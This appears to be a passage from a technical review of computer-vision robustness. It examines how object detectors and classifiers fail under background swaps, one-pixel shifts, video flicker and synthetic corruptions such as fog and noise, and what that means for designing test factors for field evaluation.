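Here P(o) is the share of images that contain the object, P(s) the share that show the scene, and P(o,s) the share that do both. Suppose chairs appear in 10% of images and libraries in 1%. If the two were unrelated, 0.1% of images would show a chair in a library, and the compatibility would be 0. If the actual share is 0.4%, the ratio is 4, its base-2 logarithm is 2, and the compatibility is 2 / 7.97, or 0.25. The scale runs from −1 to 1. Pizza scores 0.87 in a pizzeria, about 0 in a pub and −0.18 in a zen garden.

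| Detector | Misses per image | False alarms per image | AP, as a share of AP on the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | 0.81 |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | 0.87 |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | 0.93 |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | 0.89 |

The percentages are changes relative to results on the original photographs. A detector that missed 10 objects in 100 before would miss 19 after a rise of 90%, and 33 after a rise of 227%. Much of the increase in misses does not show up in AP. YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP while its misses more than doubled, and ranking the five detectors by AP would put Faster R-CNN second, although its misses rose the most. The drop in false alarms is somewhat suspect because Zlotnikov and colleagues chose backgrounds containing nothing that a detector would report.

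Lowering the confidence threshold recovers only some of the lost objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues measured the share of objects for which a detector produced any roughly correct box, even at a confidence of 0.01. In the least compatible fifth of the composites, this share fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3%.

### A peak in the middle

The share of objects with a usable box fell least, by 3.6%, in the middle fifth of the composites, ranked by how well the object fits the scene. It fell by 9.9% in the best-fitting fifth, where one would expect detectors to do best. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar scene gives the detector no helpful context, while in a very familiar scene the pasted object's lighting, size and position don't match the patterns the detector has learned. Their explanation is a reasonable guess.

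A peak like this could be an artefact of pasting, so they looked for it in unaltered photographs. They used a scene classifier to label 4,952 COCO photographs, gave each of 36,335 object and scene pairs a compatibility score, and divided the pairs into fifths by score. All five detectors again did best on the middle fifth. In the least compatible fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower and misses were 29% to 66% higher. In the most compatible fifth, AP was 6% to 14% lower. This is useful support, but the fifths contain different objects. If the least compatible fifth has more small or half-hidden objects, the detectors would do worse on it whatever the scenery. Similarly, the submarine sonar seemed to get worse when the mix of mines had changed.

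*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports in its title that object recognition "declines monotonically with semantic distance", which seems to contradict the peak. The two results may still be compatible, because semantic distance differs from how often two things appear together.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test with backgrounds grouped by a deliberately meaningless score, the similarity in spelling between two phrases, one of which names the scene. This grouping is effectively random, and misses rose by 40% to 126%. When they grouped backgrounds by the raw frequency with which object and scene occur together, the change ranged from −15% to +23%, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than in the originals. The headline range of 90% to 227% therefore depends on the compatibility scale. The averages behind it give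 equal weight to equal stretches of that scale, including those with few object and scene pairs.

They also report smaller experiments that help interpret the main one. Replacing everything except the objects in a photograph with a solid colour raised misses by 13% on average, though they fell slightly for YOLO26M. Using patterned noise instead of a solid colour raised misses by 32%. Moving an object elsewhere in its own photograph raised misses by about 16% on average. So removing the background does less harm than replacing it with a busy one, and an object's position matters even when the scene stays the same.

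### Partial repair by training

Zlotnikov and colleagues then retrained YOLO26M eight times, each time adding about 11,000 altered images to the 118,000 ordinary ones. On ordinary photographs held out from training, misses fell by 9% to 22% compared with a version trained without the additions. Every kind of alteration helped, including solid-colour backgrounds and enlarged objects, which suggests that the improvement came more from variety than from anything the model learned about context. The gains they report in AP are not separate evidence, because AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1 in every row of their results.

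The repair on swapped backgrounds was small. On a scale where 1 means performance as good as on the originals, training with swapped backgrounds raised the score from 0.35 to 0.39. (The ready-made YOLO26M scored 0.93 in the main test, so the two evaluations evidently differ.)

Zlotnikov and colleagues also claim that this training carries over to other changes, such as rotation and shrinking, with a gain of 11.3 points. But they average the retrained network's scores over four kinds of change and the baseline's over five, including the background swap, which is by far the hardest. Over the same four kinds, the baseline scores 0.872 and the retrained network 0.880, a gain of less than one point.

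### Seals in offices

A study of wildlife surveys seems to point the other way. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, trained a YOLOv9 detector to find harbour seals in drone images of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They took the 44 test images in which it had found seals, cut the seals out and placed them in 15 scenes made by an image generator, including a desert, a city and an office. The detector made no detections in only 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%). When they removed the seals and filled the gaps with ice or water, its detections disappeared from 36 of the 44 images. They concluded that its detections depend on the animal and little on the setting.

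Much of the disagreement with *ContextShift* comes from how the percentages are calculated. The 6.4% is a share of all composites, whereas the 90% to 227% is an increase relative to a small starting number. The seal detector found 97% of the seals in its test set. If it lost 6.4% of those, its misses would rise from 3 in 100 to about 9, an increase of about 200%. Conversely, the share of objects with any usable box in the *ContextShift* composites fell by about 10% on average across the five compatibility groups, which is not far from 6.4%.

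The seal study also counted failures leniently. A composite counted as a failure only if the detector detected nothing anywhere in it, so a missed seal did not count if the detector still found another seal or mistook a cloud for one. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues report such false alarms in the cloudy and studio scenes.

Some real difference between COCO detectors and the seal detector probably remains. A COCO detector chooses among 80 classes, and the scene helps, since a sink makes a cup more likely. The seal detector has one class, and its training photographs all showed seals on floating ice, so the ice could be of little use in locating a seal within a picture. A military detector with a few vehicle types, trained on images from many places, might behave more like the seal detector. One trained only on tanks in one desert might not, if few of the images lacked a tank.

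### What pasting can fake

A cut-out object differs from a photographed one in ways unrelated to its new background. It has no shadow on the ground, it keeps the lighting of its original photograph, and its edge may be too sharp. Any of these can cause a miss that looks like an effect of context. A sharp edge may also make an object easier to find than it would be in a real photograph. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues padded each seal's outline by three pixels, so the seals they placed in the desert probably still had a thin rim of Alaskan ice around them.

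Attempts to hide the seams also change the object. The standard procedure in *ContextShift* trims a pixel from the object's edge, softens the border, blurs the object slightly and adjusts its brightness by up to 15%. Zlotnikov and colleagues ran the test with five settings, from a raw paste to heavy blending, and the curve kept the same shape although the size of the loss varied. The objects in the middle fifth of composites went through the same pasting and lost only 3.6% of their usable boxes, so pasting alone can hardly explain a loss of 22.5%, unless the seams show more against ill-matched scenes.

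A better control, in the style of Xiao and colleagues, would paste each object into another photograph of the same kind of scene it came from. *How Far Is Too Far?* uses another useful control, placing the object alone on black, on white and on random noise with roughly the statistics of natural images. This shows how well a network does without a scene.

### Would "terrain" have caught it?

In the seal study, a terrain factor would have captured the average differences between backgrounds. The detector failed on 32% of the beach composites, 18% of the rocky ones and 16% of the winter ones, which together account for 29 of the 42 failures. It almost never failed in the desert, the city or the office. A tester who included the right levels of terrain would have found this pattern and warned users about beaches.

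Terrain would need the right levels, though. A tester who merged beach and desert into "sandy ground" would report a failure rate of about 16%, which is wrong for both. Terrain also would not predict which seals disappear. If the variance of the 660 results is divided as before, the scene explains about 12% of it, or slightly more if the other 13 failures fell mostly in one or two scenes. The beach figure may also describe a single beach, the same problem as with the one wood. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used one text description for each scene and the same random seed throughout, so their 44 beaches may look nearly alike.

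For the COCO detectors, terrain alone would miss most of the effect, because the harm comes from an interaction between target type and terrain. With 30 object classes and 365 scene types, there are 10,950 combinations. The compatibility score replaces them with one number, and as it increases, average performance rises to a single peak and then falls. A second-order equation can describe such a curve. This is some of the better evidence for short lists of factors, provided that the list may include a factor no operator would think of.

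Using compatibility as a test factor has practical drawbacks. Performance is poor at both the lowest and highest compatibility and better in between, so testers need at least three levels to see the difference. They also cannot determine compatibility just by looking at the ground. Zlotnikov and colleagues computed it from 1.8 million photographs, using another detector to identify the objects in them. If that detector tends to miss trucks among trees, the scale will understate how common they are.

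The usual list of operational factors would not capture texture at all. Mud, fresh paint and camouflage netting change a truck's surface but not the terrain or the target type. If networks trained on overhead images depend on texture as heavily as Burgert and colleagues found, then ploughing a field or a light snowfall could affect them a great deal, yet a test plan would list the field as "open ground" both before and after.

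## Near-identical images taken under the same conditions

A tester who learned that mud or snow matters could add it to the factor list. But any list an operator could write would put consecutive frames of a video in the same cell, because the place, light, range and target are the same. If a network finds the truck in one frame and misses it in the next, no factor on the list explains why. Pairs like these show within-cell variation most directly, and they test the claim that factors predict which images fail.

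### Video frames a fraction of a second apart

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame, the anchor, from each of 3,781 videos, plus up to ten frames on either side, all within about 0.3 seconds of it. Four trained reviewers compared each neighbour with its anchor and removed pairs in which the camera or object had moved a lot, the background or blur had clearly changed, or a distinguishing feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. This left 3,139 anchors, most with about 20 neighbours.

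Each network then got two scores, one on the anchors and one on the worst similar frame for each anchor. For the second score, a group counted as correct only if the classifier was right on every frame in it.

| Network | Measure | Anchor frames | Worst similar frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 classifier, first video collection | Accuracy | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| ResNet-152 classifier, second video collection | Accuracy | 92.9% | 84.7% |
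| Faster R-CNN detector, ResNet-50 | AP | 62.8 | 48.8 |
| Faster R-CNN detector, ResNet-101 | AP | 63.1 | 50.6 |
| R-FCN detector (on an older subset) | AP | 79.4 | 63.7 |

The classifiers in the table were the best of 45. When Shankar and colleagues scored the first detector only on whether it had put a box around the object, regardless of class, its score still fell by 12.4 points. The detectors were missing or misplacing boxes as well as misclassifying objects.

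The worst-frame score is severe because a single failure among the nearby frames counts against the network. A network that failed on a random 1% of frames would fail at least once in about 18% of groups of 20. The ResNet-152 in the first row failed on a nearby frame in roughly 17% of the videos whose anchor it had classified correctly, so failures on single frames may be quite rare. In a concurrent study with a milder measure, Gu and colleagues found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% of their accuracy on nearby frames. The milder figure is the relevant one for a commander who wants to know how many trucks the system will find. Average performance over all the frames is unchanged, so these results don't count against the claim that factors predict averages.

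A more serious worry is that the frames differ in something a tester could measure, such as slight blur, poor focus or video compression. The reviewers removed only the obvious cases. This reduced the ResNet-152's loss in the first collection from 16.2 to 14.4 points, so large visible changes were not the main cause. Training on noisy, blurred or compressed images did not help much. Dropping one type of compressed frame cut the loss from 14.6 to 10.2 points, but it also left fewer frames from which to pick the worst.

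Shankar and colleagues also tested all the networks on the same frame for each anchor, choosing the neighbour that the most networks got wrong. The loss was smaller but still substantial. Some frames are evidently hard for networks in general, and a sharpness measurement might identify them, but it would be less useful for frames that only some networks get wrong.

### Moving a picture by one pixel

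Image editing can rule out blur. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed six CNNs 1,000 ImageNet photographs before and after a one-pixel shift that people could not see. In one version, they shifted the window used to crop the photograph. In another, they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, so every pixel of the photograph was the same in both images.

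Moving the crop changed the network's answer for 5% to 14% of the photographs, depending on the network and the software package it came from. Moving the shrunken photograph changed the answer for 11% to 29%. Azulay and Weiss applied one fixed shift, whereas an attacker would search for a shift that fools the network.

The two versions differ mostly because of training. Photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it, so the networks had seen few small, off-centre objects. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for test photographs that closely resembled the training images, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for those that resembled them least. Similarity to the training data therefore predicts how often a network will be unstable, though not which of two neighbouring frames it will get wrong. A small vehicle seen from a drone is probably unlike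 most of the training images of a network that learned mainly from close-up photographs.

A tester could record a truck's position on the camera's pixel grid after the image is taken. But nobody can set that position in a field trial or predict it for a mission, because the drone's motion changes it in every frame.

### Why one pixel can matter

A CNN slides its filters across the image, so when the image shifts by a pixel, the filter responses shift by a pixel too, and their sum over the image stays the same. A network that used only such layers would not be affected by shifts, apart from edge effects. Azulay and Weiss confirmed this by training such a network on very small images.

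Downsampling makes CNNs sensitive to small shifts. To save computation, most CNNs repeatedly discard every second value, or more. In one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, these steps together downsample the image by a factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is guaranteed to leave the responses intact.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example using max-pooling, a common downsampling step that here keeps the larger value in each successive pair. Max-pooling reduces the row of responses 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position, with the end wrapping round to the start, every pair contains a 0 and a 1, and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. A later layer that detects alternating patterns would respond in the first case but not the second.

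Max-pooling takes the larger value of every overlapping pair, then keeps only every second result. The first step gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and this row moves when the input moves. The second step causes the damage because it keeps the zeros in one case and skips them in the other. The sampling theorem, a basic result of signal processing, requires samples at least twice as often as the fastest repetition in the signal. Part of this row alternates at every step, which is too fast for samples taken at every second step, so the alternation reappears as a false change in level. This effect, called aliasing, is also why wheels in films can seem to turn backwards.

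The standard remedy is to blur the row with a low-pass filter before the network discards any values. Zhang replaced each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, which exactly cancels a pattern that alternates with every value.

| | Original row | Row moved by one | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without blurring | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 and 4 |
| With blurring | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 3 and 3 |

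The strongest of these blurring filters raised by 2.1 percentage points the share of ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classified the same way at two different shifts. It also raised accuracy slightly, although blurring discards detail.

Blurring would fully prevent these abrupt changes if every later step were also linear, but CNNs contain steps that set low values to zero, which bring the changes back. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a single response is blurred and downsampled to 0, 4, 4, 0, or to 1, 6, 1, 0 if it starts one position over. Both add up to 8, but if the next step keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. In their tests with shrunken photographs, the answers of networks with blurring still changed about 15% of the time.

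*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) goes further by keeping the set of values with the strongest responses, so the sampling grid moves with the image. According to *UNet-AF* (2026), this gives perfect results for whole-pixel shifts but does not help with shifts of a fraction of a pixel, and real camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels.

### Detectors and newer networks

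A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier because it must also place its boxes. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, put each photograph in the COCO validation set on a black background at four positions no more than a pixel apart. They searched for the positions that gave a detector the highest and lowest overall AP. Faster R-CNN's AP ranged from 55.7 to 62.1, and CenterNet's, which had the widest range, from 49.2 to 57.3. The AP without any shift fell near the middle, so here too the average is stable while individual results change.

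Blurring before downsampling cut the gap between Faster R-CNN's best and worst scores from 6.4 points to 4.6. Manfredi and Wang report a similar improvement for RetinaNet, from 5.1 to 3.4, but the best and worst scores they list beside the 3.4 are 7.2 points apart, so one of those numbers must be wrong.

AP can itself exaggerate the effect of small box movements. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (Borji, 2022) found that moving a model's boxes by one pixel lowered its AP by 8.4%, and by 23.1% for small objects. This probably explains little of the gaps above, which were measured with the lenient half-overlap rule for matching boxes. A box ten pixels wide that moves sideways by one pixel still has an overlap of 82%.

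*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) repeats the one-pixel test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to see whether better networks have solved the problem. It covers newer classifiers and networks trained on very large image collections. The test shifts each crop as a slight turn of the camera would, so one column of pixels leaves the picture and another enters. The table gives the share of photographs affected.

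| Network | Label changes after a random shift | Label changes after the worst shift | Closest match changes after a random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 14% | 24% |
| ConvNeXt-L (a large modern CNN) | 2.1% | 6% | 14% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 15% | 18% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 7% | 15% |
| AFC (built to avoid aliasing) | 1.0% | 3% | 4% |

For the last column, Shifman and Weiss used each network's internal description of a photograph to find the most similar of 1,300 others in the same class. This test is strict because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal candidates. It still matters for systems that build on these networks for other tasks.

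The labels of the best large networks are more than twice as stable as those of ResNet-50. Scale alone does not guarantee this. OpenCLIP was trained on about two billion images and was no more stable than ResNet-50, though its labels came from a different procedure, which may have added some instability. AFC was the most stable but less accurate than ResNet-50. The move to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare them, has not removed the instability. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, state that ordinary transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard CNNs, and propose a version that avoids aliasing.

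It is less clear how current detectors behave, as nobody seems to have rerun the test of Shankar and colleagues on the models of 2025 and 2026. Engineers who work with video still report the problem, which they call flicker. *COVTrack++* (2026) describes objects dropping in and out of the output although consecutive frames look almost the same, and attributes this to a confidence score that fluctuates around the threshold. If a truck scores 0.52 in one frame and 0.48 in the next, a system with a threshold of 0.5 loses it, although the network's response has barely changed. AP, which uses no single threshold, might hardly reflect this, and *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) notes that most benchmarks for YOLO detectors still score single images.

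*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) gives a rough figure for drones, using networks that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. One network changed its label at 30% of image positions between consecutive sampled frames, and at 26% after correcting for the drone's movement. Nobody checked by eye that the frames were near-identical, so some of the changes may come from real differences between them.

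### Averaging over frames

An operator rarely depends on a single frame. Most systems pass detections to a tracker, which links them over time and can keep tracking an object through a short gap in detections. The best reply to the evidence above is that a single missed detection doesn't matter if the tracker fills the gap.

The strength of this reply depends on how long the misses last. One safety analysis, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), considers a tracker that drops a car after nine consecutive misses. Suppose a detector misses 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses nine given frames in a row is 0.2⁹, about one in two million. If each miss instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9⁸, or nearly 9%. Recall is 80% in both cases, so a tester who reports only recall cannot distinguish a detector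 with brief, harmless misses from one whose misses make the tracker drop cars.

Misses caused by aliasing should be brief when the camera is moving, because the object's position on the pixel grid keeps changing. If the camera is fixed and the truck is parked, that position doesn't change, and a miss could last much longer. A misleading background, such as a shed, can also persist as long as the truck stands in front of it. A tracker therefore removes much of the variation that no tester could name, and the remaining failures are more likely to have a lasting cause that somebody could find.

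Trackers can also introduce errors. Many report an object only after several detections, which filters out single false alarms. *Albireo* (2026) notes that one missed frame can then delete a confirmed object, which stays off the screen until the tracker confirms it again. To prevent this, *Albireo* keeps predicting the object's position for at most two missed frames. In *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025), warnings that switched on and off only after several consecutive frames worked much better on camera data with hand-labelled objects, but only slightly better when the system had to find the objects itself, because errors in estimated distance made the tracker split and swap them.

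Another option is to feed the detector several frames at once. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025), this helped a small detector considerably but barely helped a large one.

Testers can measure flicker by running the system on video and recording how long each gap in detection lasts. *Following the Flow* (2026), for example, reports the longest run of misses as a share of the time the target was present. *PTC-IoU* (2026) offers a score that needs no labels, because it compares the detector's boxes in one frame with those in the next. If a detector finds two cars with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and in the next frame finds only the first, with a confidence of 0.7, the score is 0.7 / (1.7 + 0.7 − 0.7), or 0.41. The score would suit recordings too long to annotate, but a truck that the detector misses in every frame does not lower it.

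## Image corruptions controlled by a severity number

A researcher can set exactly how much synthetic fog or blur a photograph contains, whereas nobody can set a truck's exact position on the pixel grid in a field trial. Researchers call such a synthetic degradation a corruption, and the standard test collections apply each one at five numbered severities. These severities are the closest laboratory equivalent of a factor with levels. They allow cleaner comparisons than a field trial because every level uses the same photographs, so differences in background cancel out. The experiments mainly test the claim that factors predict average performance in a stated condition. They also show how far results carry over from one degradation to another, and from synthetic to real weather.

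### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a collection made by degrading the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways. Three of the corruptions are types of noise, four are types of blur, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital effects such as pixelation. A severity number from 1 to 5 sets the strength of each corruption, which gives 75 test conditions. Images within a condition can still vary in how they are corrupted. For example, the algorithm generates a new fog pattern for every photograph. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions, because it is meant to measure how well networks handle degradations that are new to them.

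To summarize the five severities, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a network with AlexNet, an early CNN:

corruption error = sum of the network's error rates at severities 1 to 5 / sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, which is 100% for AlexNet by definition and 76.7% for ResNet-50. A second score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on the original photographs, so it measures only the errors that the corruption adds. The error rates below are invented.

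| Severity | Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 50% | 56% | 64% | 74% | 84% |
| Network A | 24% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Network B | 24% | 41% | 42% | 43% | 44% | 45% |

Networks A and B both have a corruption error of 215/328, or 66%, but a relative corruption error of 95/108, or 88%. They already had most of their advantage over AlexNet on the original photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in real networks. Between AlexNet and ResNet, corruption error fell considerably but relative robustness hardly changed.

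The scores also cannot distinguish A from B, although A gets worse gradually and B gets much worse at the first severity and then stays nearly level. The single score is useful for ranking networks, but a tester who wants to estimate performance in light fog needs the five separate error rates.

### The same corruptions applied to detectors

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 corruptions to three object detection datasets. The corrupted version of COCO is called COCO-C. Their score is the average AP over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, divided by AP on the original images. A Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its AP on Pascal VOC, which has fairly simple photographs, 50% on COCO, and 33% on Cityscapes, which has street scenes with many small objects. The Pascal figure uses a more lenient rule for matching boxes,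 which may account for part of the difference. Even so, the damage at a given severity seems to depend heavily on the images.

Corruption lowered the average scores of several detectors by nearly the same amount, which favours simple equations. On COCO, four versions of Faster R-CNN with different feature extractors scored between 36.3 and 41.3 AP on the original images, and all four lost between 17.6 and 18.1 points under corruption. The best detector in the comparison started at 50.6 and lost 17.9. A tester could therefore estimate a new detector's average under corruption by subtracting a constant from its original score. However, the loss from blur did vary with the feature extractor, and two detectors with more elaborate final stages lost more than 20 points.

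Michaelis and colleagues also found that the size of the change to the image does not determine the damage. Fog alters every pixel a good deal but leaves local structure intact, whereas impulse noise alters few pixels and does great harm. A standard measure of visual similarity to the original had a correlation of 0.48 with the share of AP kept, accounting for less than a quarter of the variance. Image quality scores built for human analysts may have the same weakness.

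### Training on one kind of noise

Training a network on one corruption can help it handle that corruption without preparing it for similar ones. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50s on distorted photographs in 16 categories. A network trained and tested on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, did better than people. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an earlier finding that training on one type of blur likewise does not prepare a network for other types.

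*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier paper on the same subject, offers a possible explanation. Networks may process noise as part of the object's texture, while people perceive it as a layer in front of the picture. The paper also points out that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody can train on all of them.

Researchers then began applying broad mixtures of random alterations to training images, a technique known as data augmentation, and scores on ImageNet-C improved. Mintun and colleagues (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argued that the gains are larger when the training alterations more closely resemble the test corruptions. They noted that even the extra corruptions Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning are too similar to the test set to serve as an independent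 check. A good corruption score may therefore mean only that the training and test alterations are similar, so a tester needs the contractor's list of training alterations to interpret it.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant way to improve robustness to corruptions and says it works consistently, so the question of how closely augmentations resemble the corruptions still matters.

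### From synthetic corruptions to real images

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) evaluated 204 classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic corruptions, such as artificial fog, gave little or no effective robustness to natural changes. Networks that are more accurate on standard photographs are usually more accurate on unusual ones too, so the study fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on the unusual images from standard accuracy. A network's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the unusual images lies above that curve.

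For detectors, *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides 6,782 internet images that show COCO's object classes in bad weather or as paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. A Faster R-CNN lost 55.7% of its AP on these images, compared with 49.8% on COCO-C, but much of that loss comes from images that no military sensor will encounter. On the weather images alone, AP fell from 37.4 to 25.1, a loss of one third. Some of this loss may come from a different mix of objects, since the weather images are not COCO photographs with weather added.

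Mao and colleagues also report evidence that transfer is not always weak. Michaelis and colleagues had repainted training photographs in the styles of paintings, as in the texture experiments, to make detectors less sensitive to corruptions. Training on these photographs raised a Faster R-CNN's average on COCO-O from 16.4 to 20.4. The benefit of this synthetic alteration did transfer, although the repainted photographs resemble the paintings in COCO-O. The highest scores on COCO-O came from detectors built on very large pretrained networks, but Mao and colleagues caution that these may have had similar images in their training data.

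Michaelis and colleagues had already tested the repainting on BDD100K, a set of driving images labeled by weather and time of day. The table compares ordinary training with training that adds a repainted copy of every image.

| Test images | AP in clear or daytime images | AP in test images, ordinary training | AP in test images, with repainted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, all synthetic corruptions | 36.4 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
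| Cityscapes, dense simulated fog | 36.4 | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, real snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.8 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, real night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 |

The repainted copies helped in every row, and Michaelis and colleagues conclude that synthetic and natural robustness are connected. The connection looks weak. The copies recovered 21% of the loss from synthetic corruptions and 42% of the loss from simulated fog, but only 14% of the loss from real snow and 12% of the loss at night. Another training run might also reverse gains as small as half a point. The rain row is weak evidence about rain, because images labelled "rainy" often show only a wet road.

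### One factor called "weather"

Test plans often have a single factor for weather or visibility, with levels such as "clear" and "degraded". Results for YOLOv10-Nano, a small detector released in 2024, show what such a factor leaves out. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) ran it on 1,650 COCO photographs under 17 corruptions at severities 3 to 5. They scored how well it found people, using a confidence threshold chosen on undegraded images. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

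| Condition | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original images | 0.86 |
| Fog | 0.81 |
| Frost | 0.72 |
| Spatter (water or mud) | 0.70 |
| Snow | 0.66 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Pixelation | 0.35 |

A tester who merged the four weather conditions into one "degraded" category would report about 0.72. That figure is right for frost, but six points too high for snow and nearly nine too low for fog. If a later test included more fog, the detector would seem to have improved.

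Splitting weather from noise and blur would not solve this. When Becker and colleagues compared how the detector responded to each pair of conditions, belonging to the same family, such as weather or noise, predicted a similar response only slightly better than chance.

A physical measurement makes a better factor than a label. The driving experiment simulated fog at three stated densities, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres if visibility means the distance at which an object's contrast has dropped to 5%. The ordinary detector's AP fell steadily from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog thickened, and a simple equation can describe this decline. A severity number has no physical unit, so "snow, severity 3" can't be matched to a weather forecast. Lidar researchers can instead measure the rate of real snowfall. Severity numbers may not even order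 images consistently. Becker and colleagues tested whether images move steadily away from the original as severity rises, and found that they did not for snow and pixelation.

### Inferring a detector's behaviour from one image

The main experiment by Becker and colleagues provides the strongest evidence for a short description. They represent a detector's behaviour under a condition as curves that show how recall, precision and false alarms change with the confidence threshold. If degradations affect these curves in only a few ways, a system might work out from the current image how well the detector is performing, without labels and without knowing the condition.

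They grouped the three severities of each corruption into one condition, which gave 18 conditions including the originals, and measured the detector's curves in each from labelled photographs. They then kept the detector fixed and trained a small second network, the monitor, to predict these curves from the detector's internal feature values for a single image. The target for each image was the average curves for its condition.

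The 18 sets of curves differed in a simple way. For 15 of the 17 corruptions, the curves moved further from the original ones as severity increased. Becker and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and one direction accounted for 96.6% of the variance. But when recall and false alarms had equal weight, the first direction accounted for 69% and the second for 29%, because corruptions that lower recall do not always raise false alarms. One or two directions are far fewer than the 22 to 37 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for COCO photographs. The images vary in many ways that barely affect the detector's average performance.

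On new photographs, the monitor's predicted precision-recall curves were off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for always guessing the average curve. Using the monitor to adjust the threshold for each image raised the average F1 from 0.641 to 0.660. A system that was told the true condition also scored 0.660, and the best possible score was 0.662. Recall rose from 51% to 57%, but false alarms more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.33 per image.

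Setting a separate threshold for each image worked no better than setting one for each condition (0.6604 against 0.6607). The monitor therefore detects the condition, not how difficult a particular image is. This result supports the claim about averages but does not help predict which images fail.

Becker and colleagues also trained monitors with one corruption left out of the training data. For Gaussian noise, the error was 0.085, against 0.229 for the average guess, and for fog it was 0.098 against 0.181. For glass blur, the monitor did worse than the average guess, at 0.161 against 0.099. Training on other kinds of noise probably helped with Gaussian noise, but training on other kinds of blur did not help enough with glass blur. Each result comes from a single training run.

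The approach also worked on two larger detectors, cutting the error in the precision-recall curves by 60% and 69% compared with the average guess. It failed badly in one case, YOLO11-m on pixelated images, where the monitor set the threshold to zero more than 99% of the time and the detector produced about 1.8 false alarms per image.

### Intermediate strengths and combinations

Real conditions vary continuously rather than in five steps, and they often occur together. Becker and colleagues therefore drew corruption strengths from a continuous scale and applied some corruptions in pairs. They trained new monitors on 307 conditions, including ten strengths for each of 15 corruptions, and tested them on 710 others. They fixed their hypotheses before generating the test images.

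They compared two kinds of monitor. One predicts the curves directly. The other, a lookup, estimates which of the 307 known conditions the image resembles and blends their stored curves. The table gives the average error in the predicted curves.

| Test conditions | Number | Direct prediction | Lookup | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption, new strength | 60 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.160 |
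| Familiar pair, new strengths | 234 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Pair never combined in training | 416 | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.204 |

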